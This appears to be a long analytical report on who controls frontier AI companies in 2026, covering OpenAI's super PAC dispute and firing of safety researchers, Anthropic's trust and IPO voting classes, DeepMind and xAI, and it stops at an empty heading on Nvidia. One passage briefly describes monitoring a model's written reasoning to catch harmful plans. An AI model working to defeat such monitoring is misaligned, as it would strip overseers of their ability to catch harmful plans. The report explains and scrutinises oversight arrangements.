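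On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. Two of OpenAI's technical researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the post, and Jain pointed out that they could now show it to congressional staff.

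Ten days later Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Some employees still wanted to oppose the group directly. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules. They gave about $31,000 each on average, but their total was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given.

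Brockman never announced his decision publicly. The New York Times reported it on September 30, and Lovely credited employees with forcing him to back down. Guardrails Alliance also attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The timing makes the employees' influence harder to judge, since the second donation was due by the end of March and had not arrived when they confronted Lehane in May. The Brockmans may already have had doubts, or employees may have complained earlier. But Brockman's message mentioned the effect on colleagues, so their objections probably played some part.

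Brockman's concession did little to weaken Leading the Future, since he left himself free to give again and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had also given $25 million each. A change in OpenAI's own policy probably mattered more. After employees complained, the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill, though Transformer does not establish that the complaints caused the change.

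There are reasons to doubt how separate OpenAI was from the super PAC Leading the Future. Lehane had advised on setting it up. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated advocacy group, named OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he named OpenAI, but confusion between the two had already bothered employees.

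### The firing of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

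OpenAI said at the time that the three fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the accounts the three gave on October 8.

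| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him verbally but did not put in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not complete her request |
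| Mikita Balesni | Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests | Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

They also published a joint letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, which was overseeing the Hugging Face investigation. In it they denied telling The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, which may reveal a harmful plan. The three urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access.

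OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

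The argument continued on social media and inside the company, where OpenAI sent staff a memo about the firings. The three fired employees wrote that different versions of events were circulating among staff, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang urged the remaining employees to "take a stand". They had less reason to act together than in 2023, when a planned share sale depended on keeping the company intact and Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

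Several important facts remain in dispute:

- **What the researchers shared:** OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it. It has not publicly linked the firings to METR, although Korbak says it did so when it dismissed him.
- **Wang's access:** Her account explains why she could open the executive's email. It doesn't settle whether she read anything after she stopped needing it for recruiting.
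- **The motive:** OpenAI could have had valid grounds for all three dismissals and still have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient. The public evidence doesn't settle this either way.

### Confidentiality rules and dissent

There is a strong case for OpenAI's information rules, though the company has offered little public defense of them beyond the need for "a high degree of trust". Its staff handle information that could help a competitor copy a model or help a criminal attack a computer network. Records of an investigation into a break-in at another company may also include that company's passwords, security flaws and customer data. Someone who leaks such material with good intentions can still do serious harm, even after removing the details that seem sensitive, because they may not know what an attacker would find useful.

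Outside audits also need rules. If an employee gives an auditor extra documents informally, managers may not know what has left the company, and they can't correct a misleading draft or supply missing context. A company that can't trust its staff to follow the agreed procedure may give auditors less access next time. Executives' email also contains private information about other employees, and most companies would consider reading it without permission grounds for dismissal. If OpenAI excused safety researchers from these rules, anyone could escape punishment for a leak by saying it was for safety.

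OpenAI's silence about the details is also defensible, because publishing them could expose the information it wanted to protect, further harm the researchers' reputations, or weaken its position if they sued.

The critics mainly argue that information about serious risks is usually confidential too. Employees could oppose Brockman's donations using public facts, but a researcher who thinks a model is becoming harder to monitor may be unable to explain why without describing how the company trains it. The same confidentiality rules can therefore silence safety researchers almost completely while barely affecting political critics, so OpenAI's tolerance of the super PAC dispute is weak evidence that it tolerates dissent about its models.

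Vague enforcement makes this worse. If OpenAI told its staff that Korbak had sent METR a particular kind of file without permission, they would know not to do the same. If they hear only that he communicated in the wrong way, the cautious response is to tell auditors as little as possible. Korbak's position was especially difficult because his job was to tell an outside organization about an incident that embarrassed his employer.

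OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, later said that his supposed leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. His account closely resembles Balesni's. Two similar cases could mean that OpenAI uses its rules against critics, or that safety researchers, who often work with people at other organizations, are more likely than their colleagues to break them.

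Written rules can protect dissenters if they specify in advance what an employee may share and with whom, because the employee can then cite the rule when a manager objects. A written list of what METR was entitled to see would have given Korbak a much stronger defense if he had followed it, and OpenAI a much stronger case if he had ignored it. A general ban on mishandling "sensitive information" leaves most of the discretion to the company, which also investigates the alleged violation and decides the punishment.

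Altman's supporters complained in 2023 that the directors had accused him of dishonesty without giving an example. OpenAI has now made a similarly vague public accusation against three people with much less power to answer it. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and publish a finding without revealing the confidential material. A bare summary might not convince skeptics, as the WilmerHale review showed, but the committee could at least say whether Korbak had permission to share what he shared.

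## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its 2026 share sale

OpenAI's Foundation exists because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders had to design a body to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust now has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders also gained a guaranteed majority of the general shareholder vote, whereas founders usually lose voting power as outsiders buy in.

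### Why the founders created the trust

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public, but normally only shareholders can elect or remove them. A director who votes to delay a profitable model may therefore lose their seat, while the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted its directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the mission, mainly in decisions whose effects would reach far beyond the company.

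Anthropic's solution was to let people with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The trustees can use this stock to elect and remove directors. They also receive advance notice of certain decisions that could materially affect the business, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

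Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, but otherwise they have to work through the directors they elect. This makes the trust weaker in one important respect than OpenAI's Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release itself.

### How its power over the board grew

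The trust began with one of five board seats, and its share was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. A report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, put those increases in July and November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

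But the trust hasn't always filled its board seats. It appointed Vas Narasimhan in April 2026, and a month later another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trustees had not replaced Kreps by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The table shows the board at that time.

| Director | Background | Elected by |
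|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' representative | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
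| Vacant | | The trust |

The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the board had split three to three over a risky model during those months. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat. Their delay suggests that they either didn't expect such a dispute or struggled to find a suitable person.

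Since the IPO, shareholders have elected three of the seven directors in a general vote, and the trust appoints the other four. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four appointments needs additional approval. If the founders or their allies could withhold that approval, the trust would have a free choice of only three directors, which is less than a majority.

### Who the trustees are

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in mid-2026 and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat has been vacant since August.

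The case for the trustees' independence starts with how they are chosen. Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote to one-year terms, renewable without limit, and neither the founders nor the shareholders have a vote. Trustees also have established careers elsewhere, so none needs Anthropic's approval to make a living.

Critics have reason to doubt the trustees' independence. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and trustees who choose their own successors may keep choosing people the founders would like. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The original choices don't prove bias, since somebody had to make them, but the trust would look more independent if later trustees had not been people Anthropic already trusted.

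The trustees must also give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, but Anthropic is including her under an exemption for controlled companies, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The notice requirement doesn't give her a veto, but it does give her a chance to object before the trustees commit themselves.

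The August vacancy is more troubling. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that it arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Rules against owning shares can't remove every financial motive if a trustee can hope for a senior job at the company, though Cuéllar may have been entirely independent until he left. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy, but it might discourage some good candidates.

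Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current membership fits that description. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may still judge evidence well, and Stubbs has run large scientific projects. But they rely more on Anthropic's researchers to explain what could go wrong than Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee, relies on OpenAI's.

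### Five classes of shares

For most of its history, Anthropic gave its founders no extra votes. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would change, with the aim of insulating the founders from outside shareholders. By September, the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

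The October 26 prospectus describes five classes of common stock. The table also draws on Lichtenberg for the founders' and trust's shares, and on Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, for the employees' shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | When it lapses or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Never |
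| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, but has no general vote | None | No expiry date |
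| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees who join a competitor lose their shares |

Class F and Class T votes are counted separately. Class F votes decide general matters, such as shareholders' proposals and the election of three directors, while Class T votes decide who fills the other four seats. Together the founders and the trust can choose the entire board without anyone else's support.

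Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price. The company is valued at $1.5 trillion, so the seven together own about 9% of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how to cast the controlling vote.

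### How the votes would work

If every public shareholder voted to remove Dario Amodei from the board, he would still keep his seat. The general vote fills that seat, and the founders' Class F share would give him 50.1% of the votes. If the founders also held 10% of the Class A shares, those would add about 5 percentage points, and he would win by roughly 55% to 45%. Selling more Class A shares would not change the founders' 50.1%, because all Class A shares together split the other 49.9%. Public shareholders would not vote on the trust's directors.

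The public would have more power if the founders' vote were tied. A majority of the founders who remain in their company decides how to cast the Class F votes. If all seven vote yes or no, one side must win, but if one abstains, the others could split three to three. The Class F votes would then generally follow the split among Class A shares. If Class A voted 70% for a merger and 30% against, Class F would split the same way, and the merger would get 70% of the general vote. The founders would still influence the result through their own Class A shares.

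If only three founders remained, the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, and any two of them could decide how to use it. If the Amodei siblings were among the three and agreed, they could decide without the third.

If one more founder left, Class F would disappear after 90 days and Class A would have the whole general vote. Public shareholders could then win all three general seats, but the trust would still elect the other four directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors at once. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to stop hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic after enough founders leave, which is correct if running it means choosing most of the directors.

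### Who can override the trust

The trust's critics first worried about investors' power over it. Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that shareholders might be able to override the trustees on terms that Anthropic had not published. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, later described such a power as an advantage. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports their finding that a supermajority of investors (a set fraction larger than half) could end the trust and remove its directors.

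Fried and Reiter fear that people who guard a company's mission can damage both the business and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

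Fried sees the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman at OpenAI. He thinks investors' power to abolish the trust makes the trustees more careful, because they know they "can't go too far". The argument has some force, although Fried and Reiter can point to only three companies that have tried such arrangements. It also depends on investors using the power only when the trustees are reckless, but they might equally use it when the trustees make a correct decision that is expensive.

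The IPO changed who could use this power, which on Mowshowitz's reading now belongs to the founders and employees together. Outside investors have less than half of the general vote, so they can no longer win it without the founders. Employees' Class E shares give them a vote on certain protections in the company's structure. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties.

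The founders therefore can't remove the trust's protections without support from their own employees. But employees might give it, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023. OpenAI's staff prevailed by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees have a legal way to override the trust together.

Employees might instead protect the trust from the founders. Some people join Anthropic because of its mission, and OpenAI's staff have shown since 2023 that they will oppose their leaders. Yet employees also own shares, and those who strongly disagree with the founders may leave before a vote takes place. Anyone who quits to work for a competitor loses the Class E vote.

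### What remains private

Until October 2026, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. loops found that the charter let nobody abolish the Class T stock without the trust's consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. According to Rijo, Anthropic then published that agreement, and another with the founders, as exhibits to its prospectus. This met one of the critics' main demands.

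loops had also asked for a separate Voting Agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. It doesn't appear in Rijo's list of exhibits, though that list does include a stockholders' agreement, which may have taken its place. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price of computing capacity and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding.

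The trust doesn't have to make public filings, so outsiders rarely learn what advice the trustees gave, whether management accepted it, or how they voted. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The trust can do so only indirectly, by getting its directors to vote against management or replacing them with people who will.

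### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the target range of $70 to $78 reported by Compton (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

The widely reported total of $81.3 billion covers only the initial 980 million shares, as the pricing announcement by Anthropic (2026) shows. The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) published the final figures, shown in the table, when the sale closed on November 20.

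| Sale | Shares | Amount before fees |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public by Anthropic | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
| Shares sold to the public by existing holders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Class N shares sold privately | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. The offering represented only about 6% of the company, so new public shareholders would have had little influence even with equal votes. The founders' extra votes matter more against the much larger group of investors and employees who already owned shares.

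The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. They received non-voting Class N shares. Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares.

These companies can still have influence through their contracts. According to Rijo, Google's funding agreement allows it to make up to $30 billion conditional on revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model and then missed a target, it could find that money harder to get, even if the trustees supported the delay. Google's share purchase reduced this risk, because Anthropic received about $10 billion in cash immediately and needed to draw $10 billion less under the agreement later. Zinner cautions that such contractual rights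 aren't evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic could also afford to lose some revenue. Its contracts required it to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing. The IPO money alone would cover that, and the company already had most of the money it had raised earlier. A delay of a few months would probably not threaten its survival, but a long pause would be more dangerous because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years.

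### Safety decisions that cost money

Anthropic tells buyers on the first page of the prospectus that profit is only one of the interests a PBC's directors must balance. A shareholder who lost money when Anthropic delayed a model would therefore struggle to claim they hadn't been warned. But Anthropic doesn't promise to put safety first. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the filing gives the company "wiggle room". OpenAI's directors have less discretion because they aren't allowed to consider profit in safety decisions.

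In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the other measures in a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did the same. A sensible argument for this condition is that a careful company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But the same argument could be used to excuse almost any decision to continue, because there will nearly always be a competitor.

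The company's plans sharpen this conflict. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core strategy is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. If its researchers found signs that automated AI research was producing models they couldn't reliably control, they might recommend a six-month pause. The directors could lawfully approve it, but they would be stopping work that they had told shareholders the business depends on.

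The prospectus may understate what Anthropic would sacrifice, because companies often write these documents cautiously, knowing that investors can sue over misleading statements. If so, the buyers of its shares have the wrong impression. If the prospectus is accurate, people who took Anthropic's public statements about its mission as a promise to make large sacrifices were mistaken. The high share price doesn't settle which group is right, because investors may have thought costly safety decisions unlikely or may have expected the business to do well despite them.

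### Who could delay a release

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the chief executive wanted to release a model and its testers wanted to wait, the board's safety and risk committee (Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the filing) could raise the matter with the other directors. If all four of the trust's seats were filled, the directors it elected could outvote the other three and order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

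If those directors sided with management, the trustees could remove them and choose replacements. That would take time, and the trustees would have to know about the problem. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but an ordinary product release might not require notice. The US government can intervene faster, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

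The trustees would also have to consider that founders and employees might respond by trying to override them or by leaving for another company. A trust that expected to lose such a dispute might not start one, so its formal majority could have less effect than it appears to.

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

In its filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, the trust gives the public interest a permanent place in the choice of directors, and the founders' votes prevent shareholders from using their own seats and proposals to push the company toward short-term profit. Those votes would also make it very hard for a hostile buyer to take control.

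Special voting shares don't stop investors from making their money conditional on changes, which is how investors won changes in OpenAI's restructuring. The protection also depends on the founders' judgment, because the same votes would protect them from shareholders who objected if they came to care more about winning the AI race than about safety.

Frazier is more ambivalent. He called Anthropic "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but described the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Legal powers are of little use if the people who hold them are too deferential, busy or poorly informed to act. This is true of any board, but most boards answer to shareholders who can replace them, while the trustees answer mainly to each other. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he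 and another legal scholar, Roberto Tallarita, discuss the prospectus and likewise treat it as an experiment in corporate governance.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to rule indefinitely, and the voting rules make this possible because the founders keep their share of the votes as long as three of them stay. The founders also lead the company, own large stakes in it and have the loyalty of many employees. His view goes too far if it implies that the trust is irrelevant, because the founders can elect only three of seven directors and would need employees' help to overrule the trustees. It is more persuasive as a prediction that the trustees will seldom use their majority against people they trust and depend on for information.

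Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, as Lichtenberg notes. They argue that shareholders bear the losses from bad management and should be able to replace the managers. At Anthropic, the gap between the founders' control and their financial risk will widen as they give away their shares. Charitable gifts may not reduce their voting power much. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have permanently given their votes to Dario Amodei.

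Investors who bought in the IPO knew about these terms and paid more than the target price. That weakens their complaint, but not the complaint of people who will own the stock through an index fund without having chosen it. The founders' shrinking stakes could also help the mission, since someone who has given away most of a fortune has less to gain from releasing a risky model. But the founders would also lose less if their decisions destroyed the company's value. Unequal votes therefore leave both shareholders and the public relying heavily on the founders' motives.

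### Evidence that the trust can act against management

The clearest evidence that the trust can constrain the founders would be its directors outvoting them on an expensive decision, such as delaying a model while a competitor released a similar one. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic published the reasons and the delay lasted long enough for it to lose customers. A short delay that management already wanted would be very weak evidence.

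The trustees could also demonstrate independence through appointments, without quarreling publicly with the founders. They could choose someone who had publicly criticized Anthropic's safety practices, or replace a director who had failed to challenge management. Filling vacancies quickly would also help, because an empty seat can turn the trust's majority into a tie.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use it each year to state how often they had objected to management's plans and what happened next, without revealing trade secrets. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress toward its mission that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and the same standard could apply to the trust. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee set a modest precedent by testifying that the committee had twice asked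 for a model to be delayed.

The absence of open conflict may mean that the trustees persuade management in private, or that they always give way. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement was still untested and that 10 or 15 successful years might persuade another company to copy it. Even a long quiet period would leave some doubt about the trustees' power, because OpenAI's old board also appeared able to dismiss its chief executive until it tried to do so.

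## Founders inside listed companies: Google DeepMind, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia

Anthropic's founders secured a majority of the general vote before they sold shares to the public. Other AI founders work inside listed companies on very different terms. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an employee whose superiors can dismiss him. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia, owned less than 4% of it when he resigned as chief executive in November 2026. Its directors brought him back 11 days after they announced his exit.

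### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, the founders asked Google for two unusual promises: to keep their technology out of military use and to have an ethics board oversee it. In 2019 The Economist's magazine, 1843, reported that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything.

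The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders informed their staff in April 2021.

By then the founders had little to bargain with. Before the sale they could have refused Google's offer, but afterward Google owned the company and paid its bills. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google had little reason to keep paying for a laboratory it would no longer control. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left the computers and code behind, and no rival had offered to hire the whole staff, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's in 2023.

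### What Hassabis kept and what the laboratory gave up

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. The next year it gave him the team that builds the Gemini chatbot app. He therefore has far more say over Google's products than he had when he ran a partly independent laboratory in London. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021.

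The laboratory lost much of its independence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use them. The promise about military work did not last either. Time reported that about 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, arguing that competition over AI had become global and that democracies should lead it.

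That reasoning may be sincere, and many people outside Google share it, but the founders had asked for the promise in 2014 so that it would not depend on the later views of Google's executives. Because the promise was a private arrangement between DeepMind and its new owner, only Google's own employees could have complained once Google changed its mind.

Google DeepMind's oversight is now almost entirely internal. A Responsibility and Safety Council, led by the laboratory's executives, reviews research and products, and Legg leads a second council on the risks of AGI. The Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, describes the dangerous abilities that should trigger extra safeguards. Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect that board because they hold just over half the votes. If Hassabis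 wanted to delay a model and Pichai wanted to release it, Hassabis could argue or resign, but Google has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust for him to appeal to.

Demis Hassabis's position depends on his reputation. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and if Google dismissed him, some of its best researchers might follow him to a competitor. Still, Google did not grant DeepMind independence, even when he and his co-founders asked for it together.

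### How xAI stopped being a public benefit company

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped that status without announcing it, and CNBC found the change in state records in August 2025. Musk had first sued OpenAI over its public purpose about ten weeks before the change.

Unlike OpenAI, xAI had never been a charity, so it needed only its shareholders' agreement to stop being a PBC, and Musk was the most powerful shareholder. The duty it gave up was also fairly weak, since members of the public generally can't sue a PBC's directors for neglecting it. Still, the episode shows that a PBC's stated purpose offers little protection when one person has the votes to remove it.

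Musk then combined three of his companies. In March 2025 xAI bought his social network, X, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. By that month half of xAI's 12-person founding team had left.

Deals like these are awkward because the same person has power on both sides of the negotiation. An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger, and none of xAI, would have had a stake worth $10 billion. Afterward the investor would own 0.8% of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion, a stake still worth $10 billion. But if xAI was really worth only $150 billion, that stake would be worth $9.2 billion, and the investor would have lost $800 million to xAI's shareholders. Musk owned large stakes in both companies, so an unfair price would have mattered much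 less to him. This doesn't show that the price was wrong, and xAI's owners could equally have received too little.

### Musk's votes and other shareholders' rights

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising $75 billion. Musk had long held far more of its votes than of its shares. According to a 2025 filing with the US communications regulator, he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes.

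The merger and the listing are unlikely to have cost Musk his majority of the votes, which is enough to make SpaceX a controlled company. The former owners of xAI received a fifth of the combined company. If their shares carried as many votes on average as existing SpaceX shares, and Musk had received none of them, his 79% would have fallen to about 63%. Selling $75 billion of shares on the same terms would then have lowered it to roughly 60%. His real share should be higher, because he owned part of xAI and because companies with dual-class shares normally sell the public shares with fewer votes.

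Outvoted shareholders can sometimes sue instead, but this is harder in Texas, where SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware in February 2024. Two weeks earlier, a Delaware judge had struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, that shareholders must hold before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 3% stake is $37.5 billion, and few pension funds have that much in any one stock.

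The fullest public argument over Musk's power was at Tesla, where he held only about 15% of the votes. In autumn 2025 Tesla's directors proposed to give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion if the company met a series of targets. The award would also raise his voting power to around 25%. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote, both opposed it. So did the California public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which objected to the award's size and to Tesla's dependence on one man.

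Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, replied that the company risked losing Musk if shareholders refused. Musk called the two advisory firms "corporate terrorists" and said he did not want to build a "robot army" and then lose control of it. More than 75% of the votes cast were in favor.

Musk had to persuade Tesla's other shareholders, and he succeeded partly because they feared what would happen if he left. At SpaceX he would keep his position even if the other shareholders lost confidence in him. This matters for AI because SpaceX now owns xAI's models, and nobody but Musk can win a shareholder vote there. An investor who thought a model was unsafe could complain or sell their shares, but could not replace the directors.

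### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

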